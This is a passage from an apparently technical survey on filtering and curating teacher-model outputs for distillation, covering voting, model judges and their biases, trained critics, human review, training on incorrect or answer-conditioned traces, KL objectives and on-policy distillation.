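*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), by contrast, found only 63 wrong answers among 2,912 cases of strong agreement on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (2.2 per cent), and the rate on GPQA alone was 2.6 per cent. The two works used different models and different measures of agreement, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that the reliability of a vote depends on how well the teacher handles the questions at hand. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. A developer can check how reliable the vote is for their own teacher and questions by having someone solve a few dozen of the hardest questions that passed.

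A filter can also test an example's effect on the teacher. In *Probing to Refine*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a teacher write follow-up questions about a solved problem, such as why subtraction is the right operation. They kept a follow-up only if the teacher still solved the original problem after reading the follow-up and its answer. This removes follow-ups that mislead the teacher, but a wrong answer can still pass if it doesn't affect the original problem. They then dropped problems whose follow-ups the untrained student got all right or mostly wrong, to remove the easiest and hardest material.

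### Model judges

A model judge can assess qualities that have no answer key, such as whether an explanation suits a fourteen-year-old. On questions that do have a key, it can be much worse than a simple program. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. With the judge's error rates, only about 22 per cent of the outputs kept for the hard questions in the worked example would be correct.

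*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses a judge to build training data for agents that delegate work to other agents. The teacher, GLM-5.2, produced 4,413 trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions on a task. GLM-5.2 also served as the judge, and kept the 2,871 trajectories that delivered correct work, stayed within their file permissions, actually used the intended procedure and read like normal problem-solving. As a check, GPT-6 Sol assessed 100 random trajectories by the same criteria, and its verdicts matched GLM-5.2's on 91.

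Agreement on 91 of 100 trajectories is well above chance, since two judges that each passed 65 per cent at random would agree on about 55. It shows that swapping one judge for the other would change few decisions, but not that either judge is right. One judge must be wrong on each of the nine disagreements. On the other 91 trajectories, both could be right or both could be wrong, and the comparison included no human verdicts to check them against.

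Shared mistakes are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two replies. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express this as a number of independent votes, they use

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Here ρ was 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4. A larger panel that included weaker open models had more varied errors and was worth 3.8, yet its majority was right slightly less often, at 91.5 per cent compared with 93.3.

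*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time, so requiring unanimity lets through far more errors than it would with independent judges.

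The order of the replies also affects pairwise judges' verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the two replies changed the verdict in 55.4 per cent of cases. The judges were open models from 2024, so newer models may be more consistent. Running both orders and treating a reversal as a tie removes the effect, but it doubles the number of judgements and leaves many pairs undecided.

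### Judges related to the teacher

In the agent pipeline, the same model wrote and judged the data. This is convenient and common, but models are known to favour their own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers with the names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. Better writing can't explain the difference, because both rankings are of the same answer. All eight models showed the bias, with or without a scoring rubric, and revealing the names reduced it by less than a tenth of a place.

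Model judges also favour text from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own text, but in all four families a reply got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from judges in the others. Much of this seems to be due to familiarity. Text from the same family was about twice as probable, per token, under the judge's own predictions, and accounting for that shrank the estimated family effect by 61 per cent, though this is a correlation.

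If familiarity drives acceptance, a teacher that judges its own outputs will give a higher a(x, y) to those that already have a high p_T(y | x). The teacher's habits would then be more common in the filtered data than in its original outputs. If all the outputs come from one teacher, the same bonus for each would not change their ranking, but more of them would pass a fixed threshold. With several teachers, the bonus would favor outputs from the judge's own model family.

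A related problem arises when the judge later tests the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained students on 30,000 replies from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had these teachers compare the students in pairs. Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. A student that wins 60 per cent of comparisons under its own teacher and 40 per cent under the other averages 50 per cent, so its leakage score is 20 per cent.

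The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6 per cent with one student model and 27.9 with another. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4 and 21.9, but GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero, so the problem doesn't affect every pair. The score also fell when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it dropped to 8.9 per cent with a judge from the same series as the teacher and to 2.8 with one from an older series.

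The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' writing, but a small classifier identified the right teacher among three for 82.4 per cent of replies, so the style had carried over. When another model rewrote the replies to neutralise their style, the GPT and Gemini score dropped from 17.5 to 9.0.

In a variant of the experiment that is closer to curation, the teachers only chose between pairs of replies, and the students learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. The score was then 5.2 per cent. A judge's preferences can apparently reach a student through selection alone, but much more weakly than through text the judge wrote. It is safest to test the student with a model from a different family, or with questions that have an answer key.

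### Trained critics

A trained critic, like the one West and colleagues used, can grade millions of outputs cheaply. But it learns the errors in the labels it is trained on. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20 per cent of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of judgments on individual steps of maths solutions.

A critic can be far stricter than a prompted judge. One critic in the survey accepted 2.0 per cent of wrong answers, but it also rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. In the worked example, it would keep only 315 outputs on the hard questions, but 77 per cent of them would be correct, compared with 35 per cent of those the judge would keep. The critic is usually the better choice for a developer who can always generate more outputs. However, the wrong answers used to test it were artificially corrupted, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

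Critics also add to the skew towards easy questions. One verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers in the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6 per cent in the easiest quarter. As the model it was checking improved, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent. A critic therefore needs to be tested again when the teacher changes.

Filtering by score can also change the mix of topics. Yu and colleagues scored open-ended instructions with a reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer. Typical scores differed between topics, so a single threshold for the whole set favored some topics over others. They switched to generating several instructions from each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one, so each instruction was compared only with others from the same prompt.

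### Human review and editing

People can notice a faulty step, an unsuitable tone or a strange habit without a written rule for it, but their time is expensive. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each of the 4,600 outputs that passed the judge in the worked example, the work would take 230 hours and cost £5,750 at £25 an hour, or twice as much if two people read everything. Each review would cost more than a hundred times the cent or so that Guha and colleagues paid to generate an answer. Long reasoning traces would take more time, since reading one of 11,600 tokens, the average in one of their sets, takes about half an hour.

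Developers therefore tend to have people check a sample, or label enough examples to train a critic. What they find depends on how they draw the sample. In the worked example, a random sample would suggest that 83 per cent of the data is correct, which many developers would accept, but a separate sample of hard questions would show the 35 per cent.

Reviewers also disagree. Awuni and colleagues had three graduate-level researchers compare 400 pairs of replies, then excluded one researcher under quality rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5 per cent of the pairs. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.48, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Choosing the better of two replies is more subjective than checking arithmetic, so agreement on a maths dataset should be higher. But on a task this subjective, keeping only the outputs on which both reviewers agree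 would discard about a third of the data, and the rest would lean towards clear-cut cases.

Unlike the filters, editing can add text to the dataset that the teacher would never have written. In the shirt solution that rounds £3.60 up to £4, for example, a reviewer could replace the rounding with a division by 0.9. The formula then no longer describes the result, because the student learns partly from the editor.

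When the editor is a model, a common shortcut is to show it the correct answer and have it write the reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points compared with having the teacher reason without seeing the answer, mostly because of traces that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. Checking the final answer can't catch these traces, because they all end correctly.

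### A pipeline of 2026

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MatVerse*, combine several of these methods. MatVerse is a materials-science model that they made by fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model on 149,792 examples. About a fifth of these, 30,639, are reasoning problems in text. The team handled them in three ways, depending on what they knew about the answer:

- If a problem had a reference answer, a teacher solved it without access to that answer. A program compared the two, and the teacher tried again after each failure until it succeeded or reached a limit. The teachers included Claude Opus 4.8 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models.
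- If they trusted the answer but had no working, they gave the answer to the teacher and had it reconstruct the steps. This is the shortcut that did so much damage on MATH-500.
- If the problem was synthetic and had no reliable answer, the teacher solved it ten times. The problem survived if at least six solutions agreed, and the team kept one of those solutions, preferably with complete reasoning.

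The six-vote rule works well on problems the teacher can usually solve. If the teacher is right 90 per cent of the time, the right answer almost always gets six votes. If it is right 10 per cent of the time, the right answer gets six votes on only about one problem in 7,000, so when a hard synthetic problem passes, the teacher has probably made the same mistake repeatedly.

The remaining four fifths of the data are questions about images, which went through much lighter checks. The team searched a large pool for scientific images similar to those in MaCBench, a materials and chemistry benchmark, and kept the ones that matched on both caption and appearance. A teacher model then wrote a question, an answer and a short explanation in a single step, usually more than once per image. The only later filter the team describes checks the format, and it removed 14 of 119,167 examples.

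MaCBench is also one of the three benchmarks the team used to test the finished model. A program compared the wording of the new questions with the benchmark's and marked possible overlaps, but the marked examples stayed in the training set.

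## How much curation improves the student

Filtering discards outputs and takes judge calls and reviewers' time, so a developer needs to know how much it improves the student. Results vary between experiments. In some, a student trained only on wrong answers does nearly as well as one trained only on right answers, while in others, training on unfiltered outputs, or on outputs that passed an unsuitable filter, makes a model worse.

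### Small, selected datasets

Two 2023 papers persuaded many developers that a few good examples can beat a large number of mediocre ones. *LIMA* (Zhou et al.) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, most of them from online forums. Human judges rated the resulting model's replies as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of comparisons. The paper concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it style and format. *AlpaGasus* (Chen et al.) applied the idea to a teacher's outputs, using ChatGPT to grade Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The best 9,000 or so produced a better student than the full set. Both results rest largely on judges' preferences between chat replies, which are strongly influenced by style.

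Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, found a case where a stricter filter produced a worse student. They had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, reason through multiple-choice questions about dates, and kept the 170 outputs with the right answer. When they read these, they found faulty reasoning in 28 per cent. They then trained small GPT-3 models on all 170, on the 123 with sound reasoning, and on a random 123 of the 170.

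| Training set | 1.3B student | 6.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| 170 outputs with the right answer | 38.7 | 60.4 |
| 123 outputs with sound reasoning | 28.8 | 55.0 |
| 123 outputs drawn at random from the 170 | 18.9 | 50.5 |

Training on outputs with sound reasoning worked better than training on a random mix of the same size, but adding the 47 faulty outputs back in helped even more. The test had only 111 questions, so the larger student's scores are five or six questions apart, and the smaller student's are eleven apart. A 0.3B student scored close to chance with every training set.

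### Training on wrong answers

Guha and colleagues compared answer filters by generating 63,200 answers, applying each filter, and training a student on 31,600 of the answers that remained. With maths questions, a student trained on a random draw averaged 41.6 over the eight benchmarks. Removing answers that weren't in English gave 41.1, and having a GPT model verify the answers gave 40.0. On the maths benchmarks alone, verification lowered the score from 64.8 to 61.4. Some filters did better than others for programming and science, but training on all 63,200 answers worked about as well as any of them. An earlier dataset from the same project had used answer matching and unit tests to remove wrong answers.

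A model that verifies answers also makes mistakes, so this result doesn't isolate the value of correct answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested that value directly. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 competition problems 16 times each, and a rule-based checker sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect. They then trained separate students on the two sets. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for students trained with the standard objective.

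| Student | Before training | Trained on correct traces | Trained on incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these students and two training objectives, training on the incorrect set gave 97.7 per cent of the accuracy that training on the correct set did. Counting only the improvement over the untrained models, it gave 94.7 per cent. Llama lost more than the others, about a fifth of its gain. The pattern held when Google's Gemma3-12B was the teacher and when the training questions came from science. When Qwen3-4B wrote much longer traces in its thinking mode, the 4B student scored 46.5 with correct traces and 44.4 with incorrect ones.

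The two sets differ in more than correctness. The incorrect set is 16 per cent larger, and it probably includes some traces with correct answers, about 2,500 if the checker rejected a typical 10 per cent of correct answers. Hard questions also make up more of the incorrect set, because the teacher failed on them more often, and harder questions can make better training data.

Adding incorrect traces helped less as the number of correct traces grew. With only 512 correct traces, the 1.7B student scored 20.4, and adding 2,560 incorrect ones raised its score to 26.4. The comparison doesn't show what another 2,560 correct traces would have done.

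Using a wider range of problems also made little difference. Yu and colleagues generated several sets of 64,000 candidate traces, ranging from 128 traces for each of 500 problems to four for each of 16,000. They kept only the correct traces, and the students trained on each set had virtually the same average scores.

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from leaving the data unfiltered. Its method trains a reasoning model on shortened versions of the model's own traces so that it spends fewer tokens on easy problems. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0 per cent on AIME 2025 and 53.3 on HMMT 2025, another maths contest. Training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3 and 33.3. But each test has 30 problems, so the differences are only two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. In the main results, what appears to be the same model trained with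 the same method scored 59.4 and 32.7, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The two HMMT scores for the unfiltered set therefore differ by about as much as the filtered and unfiltered scores did, so this experiment is weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of training on correct rather than incorrect traces depends on what the test covers. They used equal-sized sets of maths traces from Qwen3-8B. A 7B student averaged 53.5 on maths with either set, but on general reasoning tests it scored 51.4 with the correct set and 66.2 with the incorrect one. All five of their students did better on general reasoning with the incorrect set. The researchers suggest that incorrect traces are more varied, which keeps the student from settling on narrow shortcuts.

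Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 3,660 incorrect maths traces by type of error and put 2,599 of them under "Evaluation System". If that means a problem with the marking, as the name suggests, most of the traces labelled incorrect may have contained sound mathematics.

### Cases where the filter mattered

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used the same model as teacher, judge and student. It answers questions that come without an answer key, then checks each solution in three stages:

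1. Work out what question the solution seems to be answering, and compare that with the real one.
2. Check the facts and logic.
3. Check whether the answer is correct.

The model repeats each check several times and rejects a solution if any check fails. With eight solutions per question and five rounds of checking, this method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 59.3 to 69.3 on AIME 2026 and from 50.8 to 60.4 on GPQA Diamond.

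The clearest evidence for filtering comes from code. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered Qwen3-4B's scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench, while the best filtered sets raised them by 4.2 and 6.7 points. On two maths contests, filtering with the three-stage check gave an average gain of 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 for a prompt that only asked whether each solution was correct. Strict checks worked best with many solutions per question, because otherwise too few passed to train on. Even for code the evidence is mixed, because Lee and Liang mention an earlier method, Simple Self-Distillation, that improved code generation without any checking.

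The largest measured harm comes from showing the teacher the answer and asking for reasoning that reaches it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* compares traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 935 maths problems with and without seeing the answer, keeping only traces with correct answers. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before training, 95.1 after training on the traces written without the answer, and 78.9 after training on those written with it.

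The 16.2-point gap varies with difficulty. It is zero on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 27.2 points on AIME problems. Traces written with the answer in view are usually shorter, but length isn't the cause, because a student trained on the other set, cut to matching lengths, still scored 95.0. The student trained on traces written with the answer in view also tends to state an answer early. On 7.4 per cent of the problems it reaches the token limit without giving a usable answer, compared with 0.4 per cent for the other student.

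Scores also fall when teacher and student are different models. Training on traces from an Nvidia model lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.8 points, and training on traces from a GLM model lowered it by 10.2. Training on Qwen3-8B's traces lowered a 1.7B student's score by 6.9 points. In programming, where the model was given a reference solution and every kept trace passed its tests, scores fell by 9.5 points on one benchmark and 9.2 on another.

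The simplest remedy is to hide the answer from the teacher and use it only for checking. Showing it only for problems the teacher has failed, a common compromise, still lowered the student's score by 4.0 points. If the teacher must see the answer, it can be told to derive the result before stating it, which brought the student's score back up to 90.7. Two more neutral instructions brought it to 93.7 and 94.3.

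Developers can also repair traces they already have. The team split its traces by whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning. Training on the traces that stated it early gave a score of 64.2, and training on the rest gave 86.2, so dropping the early ones recovers a good part of the lost performance. The team also tried keeping the early traces but deleting the single line that first gave the answer, typically 1.4 per cent of the text, which raised the score from 64.2 to 88.8.

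### How much the student has left to learn

Much of the conflict goes away once the student's starting point is taken into account. When a model trains on its own unfiltered outputs, as in Lee and Liang's comparison, the average loss on a question x is

L(θ) = −Σ_y p_S(y | x) log p_θ(y | x),

where p_S is the model before training and p_θ is the model during training. This loss is lowest when p_θ equals p_S, which is the model the developer started with. Unfiltered training can therefore only add noise from the finite sample. A filter changes the target to p_S · a, rescaled to sum to 1, so any improvement has to come from the filter.

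The sampling settings also change the target. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their outputs favored tokens the model already gave high probability. Effects like this may explain how Simple Self-Distillation could work without a filter.

A student can learn from a different teacher's outputs even when nobody filters them. Most of Yu and colleagues' students were base models, which have had pretraining but little or no post-training. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. A trace with a wrong answer can still show such a model how to work through a question, state a choice and stop.

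The study of answer-conditioned traces has a similar contrast. A 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 started at 79.6 on MATH-500. Training on traces written with the answer in view raised its score to 82.4, and training on traces written without it raised the score to 89.7. Even the flawed traces helped this model, whereas Qwen3-8B started at 95.2, so its score had little room to rise and could fall much further.

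### Set size and hard questions

Filtering makes the dataset smaller, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of less data. Ho and colleagues, Guha and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues all compared sets of equal size, which makes their results more useful here than the comparison of 421 traces with 1,000. Human selection for sound reasoning beat random selection, while selection by a GPT model did slightly worse than random. Because the sets were equal in size, the difference might come from how accurate the check was.

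Comparisons between equal-sized training sets don't fully show a developer how much filtering will help, because filtering leaves fewer examples unless the teacher can supply more. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) includes a case where the teacher couldn't. It trains a student to write proofs using traces in which the teacher received hints where it was stuck, and compares this with training on correct traces written without hints. There were 768 traces without hints, one for every problem the teacher could solve alone, so this set could not grow. Training on them increased the number of attempts scoring 6 or more from 20 to 29, all on the same five problems.

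Filters also remove hard questions, which could cancel the benefit of removing errors. Fan and colleagues found that their trace lengths varied much less after filtering, because the filter mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. But Yu and colleagues have evidence that hard questions aren't essential. They selected problems that a student could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 for an 8B model and 643 for a 14B one. Training on many correct traces for these problems helped almost as much as training on traces for 3,000 random problems.

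That seems at odds with Guha and colleagues' finding that harder questions added 4 to 6 points. Their student was already instruction-tuned, and their teacher was a reasoning model that writes long traces, so difficulty may matter more once a student has learned the basic format. A cleaner test would use only questions that the teacher sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. One student would train on a correct trace for each question and another on an incorrect trace, so both would see the same questions and the same number of examples.

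### Learning a way of working

Yu and colleagues explain their results with what they call the behavioural hypothesis. They propose that long reasoning traces mainly teach a student how to organise what it already knows, by breaking a problem into parts, keeping a derivation going and checking the result. In their view, the facts in the traces matter less.

One example problem is to find the product 8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 · … · 2008/2004. The correct trace rewrites each factor as (n + 1)/n, cancels nearly everything, and gets 502. The incorrect trace does the same but starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2, so nearly every line still demonstrates the right method.

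Two experiments support the hypothesis fairly directly. In one, students improved after training on problems they could already solve, so the gains can't come from learning new answers. In the other, the 4B student trained on wrong traces, and its accuracy on those same problems rose by 21.5 points to 34.6%. If students mainly memorised what they read, it should have started repeating the wrong answers.

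*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) cites 2025 work by Dacheng Li and colleagues in which wrong final answers in the training traces did little harm, while shuffling or deleting steps did more harm. It also cites Lippmann and Yang (2025), who found that traces with the right style but wrong answers improved a model, though less than correct traces did.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested how keeping, removing or shortening the teacher's reasoning in the training data affected a student that operates websites. The student completed 41.5 per cent of tasks when trained with the full reasoning and 33.6 per cent when trained with none. When each passage of reasoning was cut off at 500 characters, it completed 31.0 per cent, and at 250 characters, 26.8 per cent. Cutting the reasoning short was worse than removing it, perhaps because the student learned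 to stop in the middle of a thought. A developer who enforces a length limit by cutting off traces could harm the student's performance in the same way.

Yu and colleagues point out the main limit of this hypothesis. Their incorrect traces came from a competent teacher, and many contain a single mistake in otherwise sound work. Students might learn much less from traces that contradict themselves or use an invalid method, so the gap between training on correct traces and training on incorrect ones may depend on how good the teacher is.

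### What the filter checks

The behavioural hypothesis also helps explain why traces written with the answer in view harm the student. These traces have correct answers, but they demonstrate a method that only works when the answer is already known. If the goal is to teach reasoning, a final-answer check wrongly accepts them and wrongly rejects the proof-like trace that miscounted by one.

Filters that target a specific defect have done better. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* first removed 121 traces in which generation had failed, for example by leaving behind fragments of hidden reasoning. The number of proof attempts scoring 6 or more rose from 25 to 41, though results at low scores got slightly worse. It then removed 219 traces in which the teacher had made no progress even with the strongest hints, which mainly helped the student finish its proofs. In both cases, the behaviour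 that changed was related to the defect removed.

*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) found a smaller benefit outside mathematics. Some of its training traces referred to the known diagnosis, which a doctor using the model wouldn't have. Removing those traces raised the student's accuracy by 0.024, on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost eliminated such references from its output. The filter discarded a whole trace because of one phrase, so a more selective version might have kept more useful examples.

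For the maths tutor, this suggests checking how the outputs go wrong before deciding what to filter. Removing the £39.60 answer to the shirt problem may do little to improve the student's reasoning. It could help more to remove traces that round numbers until they match a known answer, even though their final answers are all correct.

### Factual and safety data

A wrong answer does little harm in a reasoning trace partly because it takes up little of the text. Yu and colleagues' traces averaged 1,337 tokens, and an error may affect only a few dozen of them. In a reply that names the capital of Tanzania, the name is nearly all there is to learn, so if it is wrong, the student learns the wrong thing.

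Tian and colleagues have some evidence for this difference. They also trained students on answers to MMLU, an exam that covers subjects from law to medicine and depends much more on knowledge than competition maths does. The four Qwen students now scored 2.3 to 5.0 points higher on general tests when trained on correct traces than on incorrect ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, the advantage was 4.0 to 10.2 points and grew with the size of the student. Llama, however, had a lower average after training on correct traces. Only 23 per cent of the incorrect traces had the doubtful "Evaluation System" label, compared with 71 per cent in maths, so more of them probably contained real errors.

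Training on answer-conditioned traces made students much worse at problems that require a derivation, but the same students did not get measurably worse on MMLU or GPQA Diamond, where they only had to choose an option. How much a defect matters therefore depends on the tasks the student will have to do.

The behavioural hypothesis is a reason to filter safety data more carefully. If students mainly learn how a teacher behaves, a reply that helps with a dangerous request teaches the behaviour the filter is meant to exclude, however accurate its facts are. Average scores are also a poor guide to that risk, because a maths tutor could lose 2 per cent of its accuracy and it would hardly matter, but complying with one dangerous request in fifty could matter a great deal.

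## Fitting the student to the curated text

After curation, the developer has a list of questions x with accepted outputs y. For each pair, supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

ℓ(x, y) = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the output and p_S is the probability the student gives it after reading the question and the earlier tokens. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the surprising tokens dominate. The sum usually leaves out the question's own tokens, since the student doesn't need to learn to write questions.

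### What the loss measures

Adding the logs of the token probabilities gives the log probability of the whole output. If nobody filters the outputs, the teacher writes y with probability p_T(y), and the average loss on a question is

E[ℓ] = −Σ_y p_T(y) log p_S(y)
= −Σ_y p_T(y) log p_T(y) + Σ_y p_T(y) log [p_T(y) / p_S(y)]
= H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_S).

The second line adds and subtracts the same quantity, Σ p_T log p_T. H(p_T) is the teacher's entropy, which is higher the more its outputs vary. Training the student can't change it. The other term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when the two are identical. This version, with the teacher first, is the forward KL.

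Curation replaces the teacher's output distribution, p_T, with q, the distribution of the accepted outputs. If a deterministic filter accepts a share Z of the teacher's outputs, then q equals p_T/Z on the accepted outputs, and KL(q ‖ p_T) = −log Z. This divergence is 0.11 nats when the filter accepts 90 per cent of outputs and 2.3 nats when it accepts 10 per cent. On questions where nearly every output passes, the student is trained to match a distribution close to p_T.

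### When the student can't match the teacher

Suppose the teacher has two correct ways to find the old price of the £36 shirt, "divide by 0.9" and "multiply by 10/9", and uses each half the time. The student can learn how often each verb and each number appears, but it is too limited to make the number depend on the verb. The table shows the best such student under the forward KL and under the reverse KL, KL(p_S ‖ p_T).

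| Output | Result | Teacher | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 0.9 | £40 | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Multiply by 10/9 | £40 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Divide by 10/9 | £32.40 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.9 | £32.40 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The forward KL becomes infinite if the student gives zero probability to anything the teacher writes, so the student has to cover both methods, and half its outputs are mixtures that the teacher never produces. The reverse KL becomes infinite if the student writes something the teacher never would, so the best student uses only one method, and it can be either. A filter can't prevent the £32.40 answers, because every example in the dataset is correct.

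Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove a general version of this. For a model with the usual output layer, at a point where small changes to the weights no longer lower the forward KL,

H(student) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student),

averaged over the training data. In the shirt example this is log 4 = log 2 + log 2. The right-hand side is also the average training loss, so anyone can test the identity without knowing the teacher's probabilities. They did so on the open OLMo 2 models and found that entropy matched the loss closely at every size, both after pretraining and after fine-tuning. Larger models had lower values of both. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that language models tend to leak probability onto text outside their data, and are less prone to overconfidence in the likeliest tokens. This is an average over the training data, so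 a student may still be overconfident on particular questions, especially new ones.

### Training on the teacher's text and running on the student's

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it predicts from text it wrote itself. If it writes something the teacher never would, it has no training example of how to continue. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being such a departure, a 500-token answer avoids one with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. For a reasoning trace of 11,600 tokens to have an even chance of avoiding one, the chance per token would have to be below one in 16,000.

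Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the standard analysis to 2011 work by Ross and colleagues on imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. Let T be the number of steps, ε the learner's error rate on the expert's path, and 1 the most that any step can cost. If a single slip can ruin everything after it, a slip at step t costs up to T − t, and the total is at most

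Σₜ ε(T − t) ≈ εT²/2.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, that is about 125 steps' worth of damage.

If the learner practises on its own path instead, and the expert shows the right move at each point the learner reaches, the bound grows with T rather than T². If each slip adds at most u steps' worth of error, the total is roughly uεT, or 5 steps' worth when u is 10. This assumes that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Also, ε is now the error rate on the learner's own path, which may be harder to keep low. The T² figure is a worst case, because a student that has learned to check its working may notice a slip and correct it.

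Fine-tuning can harm a student even when the teacher is the same model. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers to a broad set of chat prompts, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate. Lu's explanation is that noise in each finite batch shifts the model slightly, so it is then training on text from a model that differs from itself. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

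### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own path, with the teacher scoring each token. Agarwal and colleagues' generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) treats this as one end of a range. Liu and colleagues give its objective as

L = (1 − λ) · E[D(y), y from the dataset] + λ · E[D(y), y from the student],

where D(y) is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of y. With λ = 0 the student learns soft labels on fixed text, and with λ = 1 it learns only on text it wrote. The divergence can be the forward KL, the reverse KL or a blend.

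Lu, writing for the company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, used λ = 1 and the reverse KL. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes replies to a batch of questions.
2. The teacher reads each reply in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given each token the student chose.
3. A program scores each token as Aₜ = log p_T(yₜ) − log p_S(yₜ).
4. The update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

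The average of Aₜ over the tokens the student might have written is the negative of the reverse KL. In the shirt problem, the student gives "add" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and the teacher gives it 0.03, so if the student begins with "add", Aₜ is −3.0. In Lu's example, a 4B student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows from the earlier tokens.

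A final-answer filter, by contrast, would throw away the whole reply without locating the mistake. On-policy distillation also takes much less compute than the alternatives Lu compared it with. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60 per cent on the AIME 2024 maths contest after fine-tuning on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts. On-policy distillation raised that to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. Extrapolating the trend, Lu estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would need about 2 million examples to reach the same score.

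On-policy distillation used about a ninth of the baseline's computation if the fine-tuning examples already exist, and about a thirtieth if the teacher must first generate them. Lu estimates the saving in processor time at closer to 18-fold than ninefold, because scoring text is easy to spread over many processors. These ratios are rough because the baseline is an extrapolation. Lu also calculated the method's computation for a 32B teacher but used an 8B one, which had worked slightly better.

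The Qwen team's figures, which Lu reproduces, don't depend on an extrapolation. Reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model's score on the same contest from 55.0 to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0 to 74.4 in 1,800.

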